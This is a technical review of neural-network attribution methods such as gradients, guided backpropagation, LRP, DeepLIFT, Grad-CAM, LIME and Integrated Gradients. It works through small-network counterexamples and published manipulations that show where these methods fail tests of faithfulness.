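# How common saliency and relevance-propagation methods fail tests of faithfulness

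## The methods and what a faithful attribution would be

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. They assign each input variable (a pixel of an image, a word of a text) a number, called its attribution, that is meant to measure how much the variable contributed to the output. When the inputs are pixels, people usually view the attributions as a heat map laid over the image, called a saliency map. Most of the widely used methods date from 2013 to 2017. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers have since applied attribution to vision transformers, image generators and large language models. It also shows nine popular methods producing clearly different maps for one photograph of a bird.

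Such disagreement raises the question of whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network computed. Answering this for a particular method requires knowing exactly what the method calculates.

### A classifier, its logits and its gradient

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers x_1, …, x_n, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel if the image is in colour. A linear layer turns these into new numbers. For each unit j of the next layer (a "neuron") it computes

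z_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j

where training has set the weights w_ij and the bias b_j. A ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces z_j by max(0, z_j), so positive values pass and negative ones become zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it serves as an input to the next linear layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which are linear layers that apply the same small filter of weights at every position. Each filter yields its own grid of activations, a channel. Between convolutions there are often max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood.

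The last linear layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, partly because the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" falls. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, avoided probabilities for this reason when they synthesized images that maximise a class's score. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give another reason. Suppose a squashing function maps the sum of two inputs to a value between 0 and 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the active input gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because the output had no room left to rise. Each active input contributes 100 in both cases if contributions are measured on the sum itself.

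The gradient of a logit S consists of one partial derivative ∂S/∂x_i per input, the rate at which the logit changes when x_i changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in one pass from the output back to the pixels. At a linear layer it multiplies the signal by the same weights that the forward pass used. At a ReLU it passes the signal through unchanged if the ReLU's input z was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Since a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the network is exactly linear in some neighbourhood of almost any input. Within that neighbourhood the gradient gives the exact change in the logit, but it carries no information about what happens once an input moves far enough for some ReLU to switch on or off.

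### Gradient, and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the gradient as a saliency map, reasoning from the linear case. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order approximation around the given image is, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives. The saliency of pixel i is therefore

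a_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

with the largest value over the three colour channels if the image has them. High values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The absolute value has a cost, which Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*: evidence for the class and evidence against it look the same.

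There is also a gap between sensitivity and contribution. A pixel with value 0 and weight 5 adds nothing to a linear score, yet its gradient is 5. Gradient times input closes this gap for linear models:

a_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

Shrikumar and colleagues described this product in 2016 as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact, and the attributions add up to the score minus the bias. For a network with ReLUs it can be wrong whenever setting the input to zero would switch a ReLU on or off. The formula also implicitly uses zero as the reference point. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always receives an attribution of 0, even where the network has learned to detect darkness.

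### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, aimed instead to show the pattern in an image that excited a particular unit deep in the network. Their deconvolution method keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse. It first undoes the pooling by returning each value to the position where the forward pass found the maximum (these recorded positions are called switches). It then applies a ReLU to the signal, because activations in the forward pass are never negative, and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. It repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels.

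Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation at every step except the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks a signal according to the sign of what entered the ReLU on the way forward. Deconvolution ignores that and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, applies both conditions. Write z for the forward input to the ReLU, R for the signal arriving from above, and 1[…] for a factor that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not:

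- gradient: R · 1[z > 0]
- deconvolution: R · 1[R > 0]
- guided backpropagation: R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0]

With signals of size 5 the four possible cases come out as follows.

| Forward input z | Signal R from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

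The third row is odd if we read the result as a contribution. The ReLU was off, so nothing flowed through it to the output, yet deconvolution still sends a signal of 5 back through it. In the second row, the neuron was on and lowered the score, but both modified rules discard this negative effect. Springenberg and colleagues did so on purpose, to exclude neurons that reduce the activation they wanted to picture, and they state that neither method computes a true gradient. They favored guided backpropagation for the look of its images, which were sharper than deconvolution's and did not depend on having switches.

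### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output score as a quantity, called relevance, and pass it back through the network so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods, each defined by its rule for how a neuron splits its relevance among its inputs.

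The plainest rule splits in proportion to what each input fed into the neuron. With z_ij = x_i w_ij for the amount that input i sent to neuron j, and z_j for the sum including the bias,

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

If z_j is close to zero, these shares explode. LRP-epsilon therefore adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the sign of z_j:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The stabilizer and the bias each absorb a little relevance, so the totals match only approximately. If a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the rule can give the same result as gradient times input.

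LRP-alpha-beta avoids the small denominator in another way, by handling positive and negative amounts separately. Let z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ be the positive and negative parts of z_ij, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ their sums over the inputs, with the matching part of the bias included:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues write a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1. The rule that later work calls "alpha 2, beta 1" is therefore α = 2 and β = −1 in their notation.

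A single neuron shows how much the rules differ. Let y = ReLU(3a − b) with a = b = 1, so y = 2, and suppose the neuron has relevance 2 to distribute to its inputs. Input a contributes 3 to the sum and input b contributes −1.

| Rule | Calculation for a | Calculation for b | Result (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (3 / 2) · 2 | (−1 / 2) · 2 | (3, −1) |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 (z-plus) | (3 / 3) · 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
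| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 · (3 / 3) · 2 | −1 · (−1 / −1) · 2 | (4, −2) |

Every row adds up to 2, so conservation gives no basis to choose among them. Deleting each input in turn doesn't settle the choice either, because no row matches both results. Setting a to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, a loss of 2, which matches the z-plus row. Setting b to 0 raises the output from 2 to 3, which matches the −1 in the proportional row.

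The z-plus rule has a derivation of its own. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, wanted a principle for choosing among LRP rules, and took it from the Taylor expansion. Their idea is to find a root point, a nearby input at which the function is zero, and to read the attributions off the first-order terms between the root and the actual input. For a whole network such roots are hard to find, so Deep Taylor Decomposition looks for one at each neuron separately. Take a neuron with R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j), non-negative inputs and a bias of zero or less. Shrink all inputs that have positive weights by a common fraction t and leave the rest alone. The value inside the ReLU then falls by t · Σ_i z_ij⁺, and it reaches zero when t = R_j / Σ_i z_ij⁺. The first-order term for input i is its weight times the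 distance it moved, which gives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺) · R_j

Without a positive bias, the z-plus rule is the same as LRP with alpha 1 and beta 0. The derived rule depends on the choice of root. If any real-valued input is allowed and one takes the nearest root, relevance is distributed in proportion to the squared weights, w_ij². Montavon and colleagues derive another rule for pixels, which lie between a darkest and a brightest value, and keep z-plus for the higher layers. Using different rules in different layers of one network later became common under the name composite LRP.

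### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains why the output differs from what it would be on a neutral input, rather than how it reacts to a small change. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) ask the user to choose a reference input, usually called a baseline, then run it through the network and record the activation of every neuron. For images of handwritten digits, they used all zeros, which is the background colour. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

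Write Δ for the difference between a value on the actual input and on the reference. In a linear layer input i contributes w_i · Δx_i to the difference Δz. At a ReLU the Rescale rule uses the multiplier

m = Δy / Δz

in place of the derivative, and switches to the derivative when Δz is too small to divide by. Multipliers combine through the layers just as derivatives do under the chain rule, and multiplying the final one by Δx_i gives the attribution. The attributions add up to the output minus the output on the reference. Ancona and colleagues proved that the whole procedure amounts to backpropagation with one substitution: at each nonlinearity f, the average slope between reference and actual value, (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰), stands in for the slope at the actual value. LRP-epsilon fits the same template with f(z) / z.

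With a reference of zero, Rescale gives the inputs of the neuron above attributions of (3, −1). Shrikumar and colleagues saw a problem with attributions like these. The minimum of two numbers can be written as min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). For p = 3 and q = 1, the ReLU term is the neuron above, and subtracting its attributions from p leaves 0 for p and 1 for q. The smaller number gets all the credit, although the minimum depends on both.

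Their second rule, RevealCancel, repairs this by treating the positive part P and the negative part N of Δz as two separate causes and averaging over the two orders in which they could arrive:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + P) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + P + N) − f(z⁰ + N)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + N) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + P + N) − f(z⁰ + P)]

The inputs that make up P share Δy⁺ in proportion to their size, and those that make up N share Δy⁻ in the same way. For the neuron, P = 3 and N = −1, so Δy⁺ = ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−1) = −0.5. The attributions are therefore (2.5, −0.5). In the minimum, each number now gets one half.

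### Grad-CAM and LIME

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where each channel k is a small grid of activations A_k. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions p of the channel to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the channels:

α_k = average over p of ∂S/∂A_k(p)

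map(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k(p))

The map is as coarse as the grid, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the product still loses information because guided backpropagation discards negative signals.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image it first cuts the picture into patches of similar colour. It then makes many copies with random patches blanked out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's score from the list of patches present. The coefficients of the simple model are the attributions. Deng and colleagues give the general form in their survey as

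choose g to minimise L(f, g, N_x) + C(g)

where f is the classifier, g the simple model (usually linear), L the mismatch between the two on samples N_x from around the input x, and C a penalty for complexity. The mismatch gives copies close to the original more weight. The user settles how to cut the patches, what to blank them with and how fast the weight falls off.

### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

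Two further methods serve as points of comparison, because each rests on a stated list of properties. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Its attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′). This property is completeness, the same one that DeepLIFT has under another name.

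The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Applied to a network, it adds the inputs one at a time to an empty starting point, records how much the output changes when input i joins, and averages this change over all possible orders:

a_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs without i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) lists four conditions that together determine the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, completeness (under the name "efficiency"), and zero attribution for inputs that never change the output. On the example neuron, with absent inputs set to zero, the Shapley values are (2.5, −0.5), which RevealCancel also gives;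 Integrated Gradients gives (3, −1). The conditions determine a unique answer only once "absent" is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing an absent input with a reference value from averaging over the values it tends to take given the other inputs. These two definitions generally give different Shapley values when inputs depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels do.

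### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects the network's computation, as distinct from plausibility, which is how well it fits what a viewer expects to matter. Viewers can easily confuse the two because they see only the attribution map.

A faithful map may not look right to a person when a classifier relies on something unexpected. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to an aeroplane detector (an older kind of classifier, not a neural network) and got maps in which blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane" while the tails of planes counted against it. Such a map may accurately describe a detector that learned from photographs of planes in the sky, even though it looks wrong to someone who expects the plane to be highlighted. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel deep in their network that responded most strongly to image patches with little obvious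 in common. Their reconstructions suggested that it was responding to grass in the background. In both cases, a method that always outlined the foreground object would have looked better but hidden the role of the background.

Much of the early support for these methods was evidence of plausibility. The comparison between guided backpropagation and deconvolution was based on image quality. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to locate objects in a public localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the task. That is a respectable result for a network that never saw an object's outline. But maps score well in this test when they fall on the object, so a faithful map of a network that used the background would score badly. A colour segmentation step also spread the highlighted area over the rest of the object before scoring, so the error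 rate doesn't measure the gradient alone.

Whether a map is faithful depends partly on what its user takes it to show. Montavon and colleagues trained a small network to detect one handwritten digit next to a distracting one, and criticized gradient-based maps for giving considerable relevance to the blank border of the image. The criticism is reasonable if the maps are meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the score. But they were correct about sensitivity, since a large derivative at a border pixel means that changing the pixel would change the score.

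### No answer key

There is usually no correct map to check each map against, because a trained network's computation is not divided into one portion per pixel. This is a problem even for someone who has the weights and can retrace every multiplication.

Deng and colleagues (2023) give a toy function in which the score for "study room" equals 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. The term worth 3 depends only on the book, while the term worth 2 requires all three objects. Deleting one object at a time credits the book with 5 and the desk and lamp with 2 each, which adds up to 9. The Shapley value splits the joint term evenly, so the book gets 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each, which adds up to 5. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and knowing the function completely does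 not help to choose between them.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and amounts to asking which set of properties one prefers. Deng and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that if exactly one faithful attribution exists, methods that disagree cannot all be faithful. The inference is valid, but the sources reviewed here give little reason to accept its premise, so disagreement alone does not show that any method is unfaithful.

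Some attributions are still wrong under any reading. If we add a fourth variable, "window", that the study-room function ignores, any method that gives the window a contribution is wrong, regardless of how it handles joint terms. A method is also wrong if its map stays the same when the network is changed to compute something unrelated. So the practical way to test a method is to name a property that every faithful attribution must have and look for a case where the method violates it. Researchers have looked for such cases by working through small networks by hand, writing proofs, replacing learned weights with random ones, deleting the pixels a method ranks highest, and building networks whose evidence they know in advance.

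Violating a requirement refutes a method's claim to be faithful in general, but satisfying one is much weaker evidence that the method is faithful. Montavon and colleagues required heat maps to have no negative values and to add up to the network's output, then pointed out two maps that satisfy both requirements for every image. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Neither contains information about where the evidence lies. Bach and colleagues had made the same point about conservation alone, the requirement that the values add up to the output. Their example was a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

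Successful experimental tests have the same weakness. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over images and found that a channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvolution picture. They took this to validate their other pictures. But any picture drawn in the right region would have passed, including a plain copy of that part of the image, so the test supports the location but doesn't check the detail inside it.

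Showing that a method lacks some property refutes it only if a faithful attribution must have that property. Requiring positive maps, for example, assumes that an image contains no evidence against the class, which Ancona and colleagues found to be false on the tasks they studied. It is also false for the neuron ReLU(3a − b), where b lowers the output but the z-plus rule, which never assigns negative relevance, gives b zero. Failing a positivity test therefore does not count against a method. Similarly, the raw gradient does not add up to the output, but this is a defect only if someone reads it as a list of contributions. Even a valid counterexample on a network of two or three neurons shows only that a method can fail, not how often it fails on the networks people use.

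## Counterexamples on very small networks

On a network of two or three neurons, anyone can work out an attribution by hand and compare it with everything the network does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used such networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because, in experiments on large ones, they could not tell whether a problem came from the attribution method, the model, or side effects of altering the images. They proposed two requirements for attribution methods and argued that most existing methods failed at least one.

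### An input that matters but receives zero

The first requirement, Sensitivity(a), concerns a baseline and an input that differ in a single variable. If the output differs between the two, that variable must receive a non-zero attribution, since nothing else changed. (Sensitivity(b) is the converse: a variable that the function ignores must always receive zero.)

The gradient violates Sensitivity(a) on a network with one input and one ReLU:

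f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output of the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore changes the output by 1. But the ReLU is off at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from baseline to input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT gives the same result in one step. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1.

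The gradient is zero at x = 2, which is correct for small changes around that point but wrong as a measure of what x contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues add that this flaw makes gradient maps highlight irrelevant features in practice. They support this with a visual comparison of maps, including one for a photograph of a fireboat. Such a comparison tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

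Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP and DeepLIFT with handling flat regions like this one, but LRP's proportional and alpha-beta rules fail here. At x = 2 the hidden neuron's activation is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output, which comes entirely from the constant 1. Because these rules distribute relevance according to each neuron's contribution, they assign none to the hidden neuron or to x. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that LIME offers no guarantee, because all the samples it draws around the input may lie on the flat part.

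Deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail even where the function is not flat. At x = 0.5, for example, the gradient is 1. But the ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so the signal propagated back to it is −1. Both methods discard negative signals, so they give x an attribution of zero at every input.

### Two wirings of one function

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input. The second requirement, implementation invariance, is that a method must give such networks identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that dividing credit for an output among the inputs makes no reference to how the network is built. They add that a network often has more weights than its function needs, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights but the same function. The explanation should not depend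 on which of these weights training happens to produce. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly defends the requirement on the grounds that attributions may otherwise encode unimportant features of a model's structure.

The gradient is invariant because it depends only on the function, not on which network computes it. Integrated Gradients is also invariant because it is calculated from gradients. LIME, the Shapley value and simple deletion of inputs are invariant too, since they use only inputs and outputs.

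DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, and Sundararajan and colleagues trace its failure to the fact that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. The inequality they print to show this is actually an equality for a simple chain of neurons, because the middle difference cancels:

(Δf / Δh) · (Δh / Δg) = Δf / Δg

DeepLIFT can fail when a neuron has two or more inputs, because the average slope of the neuron's ReLU then depends on all of them. A counterexample needs a network with at least two inputs, because with only one, completeness forces DeepLIFT to assign that input the whole change in the output, however the network is wired.

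The appendix to their paper supplies a pair of networks with two inputs:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks F and G differ in whether they subtract 1 after the first ReLU or before it, but they compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or less in both networks, so both output 0. At the input x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0), both output 0.

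In F, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of ½. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1. The attributions are 3 · ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 · ½ = −0.5 for x₂.

In G, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, which gives a multiplier of 1. The output of the inner ReLU on x₁ − 1 rises from 0 to 2 as its input rises from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The attributions are therefore 3 · ⅔ = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both networks' attributions add up to 1, but nothing about the function explains why x₁ should get a third more in the second network.

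The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Attributions in F | Attributions in G |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley value | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
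| LRP-epsilon, bias takes a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-epsilon, bias takes no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP z-plus | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives both networks in this pair the same attributions, but it can give different attributions to equivalent networks with three inputs. For example, ReLU(a + b − ReLU(c)) and ReLU(ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(c)) are the same function. At a = 3, b = −1 and c = 1, with a baseline of zeros, RevealCancel's attributions to (a, b, c) are (2, −0.5, −0.5) for the first and (1.875, −0.375, −0.5) for the second. The difference is small in this example.

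Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are consistent across F and G, but both wrongly assign zero to x₂. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and the gradient with respect to x₂ at the input is −1. In their main text, Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the error to ReLUs that are off at the input. That cannot be the reason here because every ReLU is on, and deconvolution also ignores whether a ReLU was on. In the appendix, they correctly explain that the backpropagated signal arriving at ReLU(x₂) is negative for all inputs and both methods discard it.

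### How the bias settles the verdict on LRP

Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that break implementation invariance on this pair of networks. Whether LRP-epsilon does so depends on whether the rule assigns part of the relevance to the constant −1.

Suppose the bias also receives relevance. In F, the outer neuron receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, which add up to 1. Each gets relevance equal to its contribution, so the inputs get (3, −1) and the bias gets −1. In G, the outer neuron receives 2 from the hidden neuron and −1 from x₂. The hidden neuron's relevance of 2 then splits into 3 for x₁ and −1 for its bias, so the inputs again get (3, −1).

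Now suppose that only the inputs can receive relevance. In F the contributions 3 and −1 sum to 2, so dividing the output of 1 proportionally gives (1.5, −0.5). In G the outer neuron has no bias, so it passes on 2 and −1 as before, but x₁ is now the only input that can receive the hidden neuron's relevance, so it receives all 2. The result is (2, −1), and invariance fails by the same amount as for DeepLIFT.

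The first version agrees with gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues prove that this always happens under three conditions: the bias takes its share, epsilon is small enough to neglect, and all nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proof works backwards from the output. Assume that the relevance of each neuron j in some layer is its activation x_j times the derivative of the output with respect to it, g_j. For a neuron i one layer below, the proportional rule gives

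R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · x_j g_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · (x_j / z_j) · g_j

For a ReLU, x_j / z_j equals the derivative, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The sum is therefore the chain rule, and R_i is x_i times the derivative of the output with respect to x_i. If the bias receives no relevance, the denominator is z_j − b_j instead of z_j. In F, this changes the outer neuron's ratio from 1 to ½.

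The ReLU condition also matters. A sigmoid, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful maps on networks with sigmoids.

On ReLU networks, the version of LRP that assigns relevance to the bias satisfies implementation invariance, so it is too broad to say that LRP violates it. However, this version computes the same thing as gradient times input, so it also gives zero attribution at saturated inputs.

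### Changing the value that stands for black

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further requirement, input invariance. Suppose we add a constant vector m to every input, and change the bias of each neuron in the first layer to compensate:

b′ = b − Σ_i w_i m_i

The first layer then computes the same activations as before, so the new network produces the same output for each shifted image as the old one did for the original. The weights and gradients are also the same. Kindermans and colleagues require the attributions to stay the same too.

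For the earlier example neuron, ReLU(3a − b) with a = b = 1, gradient times input assigns (3, −1) to the inputs. If we lower both inputs by 1, to 0, and add a bias of 2, the output is still 2, but gradient times input now gives (0, 0). LRP-epsilon also gives (0, 0) if it assigns a share of the relevance to the bias, since the bias now receives all of it.

To test this on a trained network, Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and reached 98.3% accuracy on pixels encoded from 0 to 1. The second network took the same images encoded from −1 to 0. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Gradient times input maps changed, and so did those from LRP, which the researchers treated as Deep Taylor Decomposition with a root point of zero. Integrated Gradients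 maps changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image, because the black baseline shifted from 0 to −1 with the inputs.

This choice of encoding arises in practice. In their MNIST experiments, Ancona and colleagues represented the background as −1 and the strokes as 1. Zero then stands for mid-grey, so gradient times input can assign credit to the blank background, which it cannot do when the background is 0. The encoding therefore determines whether the map can show evidence in the background, even though it leaves the predictions unchanged.

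Kindermans and colleagues then picked shifts designed to mislead. To make gradient times input draw a picture ŝ of their choosing for one image x, they solved for the shift at each pixel:

m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

The product of the shifted image and the gradient is then exactly ŝ. A hand-drawn cat was used as ŝ, and the shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The maps for gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method that did not, because it takes its root point from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the data, so constant shifts cancel out.

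For methods with an explicit baseline, the failure comes from the choice of baseline. If we shift the baseline by the same m as the input, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT attributions. In the cat experiment, the "black" baseline was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value and was not shifted with the input. Gradient times input and LRP have no baseline to adjust, so their dependence on encoding is a real defect in methods meant to measure contribution.

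Guided backpropagation passes this test because the shift changes neither the weights nor which ReLUs are on, but it still assigns zero to x₂ in both F and G. Networks with identical predictions for every input have identical gradients, since identical functions have identical derivatives. Kindermans and colleagues caution that both gradients and guided backpropagation would differ between such networks if their weights differed, which is mistaken for gradients.

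### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax function depends only on differences between logits. If we add the same number to all of them, every probability stays the same, and the number may itself depend on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that logit gradients can be almost anything. Let g be any function of the input and replace each logit z_i by z_i + g. The gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. The gradient of the log-probability does not:

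∇ log p_i = ∇z_i − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Adding ∇g to every term on the right contributes ∇g − Σ_j p_j ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a network has three inputs, a, b and c, all equal to 1, and its logits are 2a for "cat" and b for "dog". The probability of "cat" is 73%. Adding 5c to both logits leaves it at 73% for every value of c, but the "cat" logit now has a larger gradient with respect to c than to either other input.

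Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a pretrained image classifier, by adding the same term to every logit. The term was 10 times the sum, over all channels, of the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer. No prediction changed, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the target class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed where they were. The strength of the effect is a little puzzling, because standard Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions. The added term should therefore raise every channel's weight equally, which would alter the map without obviously pulling it into a corner. Implementation details may play a part.

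Lerma and Lucas show that further training would not remove such a term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and has zero derivative with respect to the shift. They had already argued in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that two training runs could end with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. Neither paper shows that this happens in ordinary training.

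Unlike in the F and G example, the logits of the altered network are different functions of the image from the original logits. An explanation of a logit should therefore change, and it would also change under Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value. The example is a reason not to explain a single logit when the question is why the network preferred one class. The difference between two logits avoids the problem because g cancels, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

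Using gradients of the loss instead does not fully solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave of small amplitude ε and high frequency m to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its gradient by up to mε in each input variable. When the network is confident, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so even slight noise from training can dominate the saliency map.

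Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that moved the logit gradients either closer to those of the true image distribution or further away. The first kind of penalty improved the maps and the second made them worse, judged both by eye and by the networks' accuracy after the researchers replaced the pixels ranked least relevant. In one comparison, gradients from a network with a better image model identified the pixels unimportant to a standard network better than the standard network's own gradients did. These results fit the hypothesis, but the penalties also changed the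 classifiers, and the main one reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers at all.

### Whether an explanation may depend on the wiring

Several developers of LRP reject the premise behind implementation invariance. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the use of a model's internal structure as a feature of propagation methods. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, write that these methods are based on a message-passing view of a prediction, which by design depends on the model's structure.

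This argument has some merit. If faithfulness means agreement with what the network computed, two networks that reach the same output through different intermediate steps did not compute the same thing. DeepLIFT's attribution of (2, −1) is a fair description of G, where one hidden neuron passes on 2, the other passes on 1, and the output is the difference. In F, the threshold of 1 applies to both inputs together, and DeepLIFT gives different numbers. That difference might be useful to a reader who wants to know how each network reached its output.

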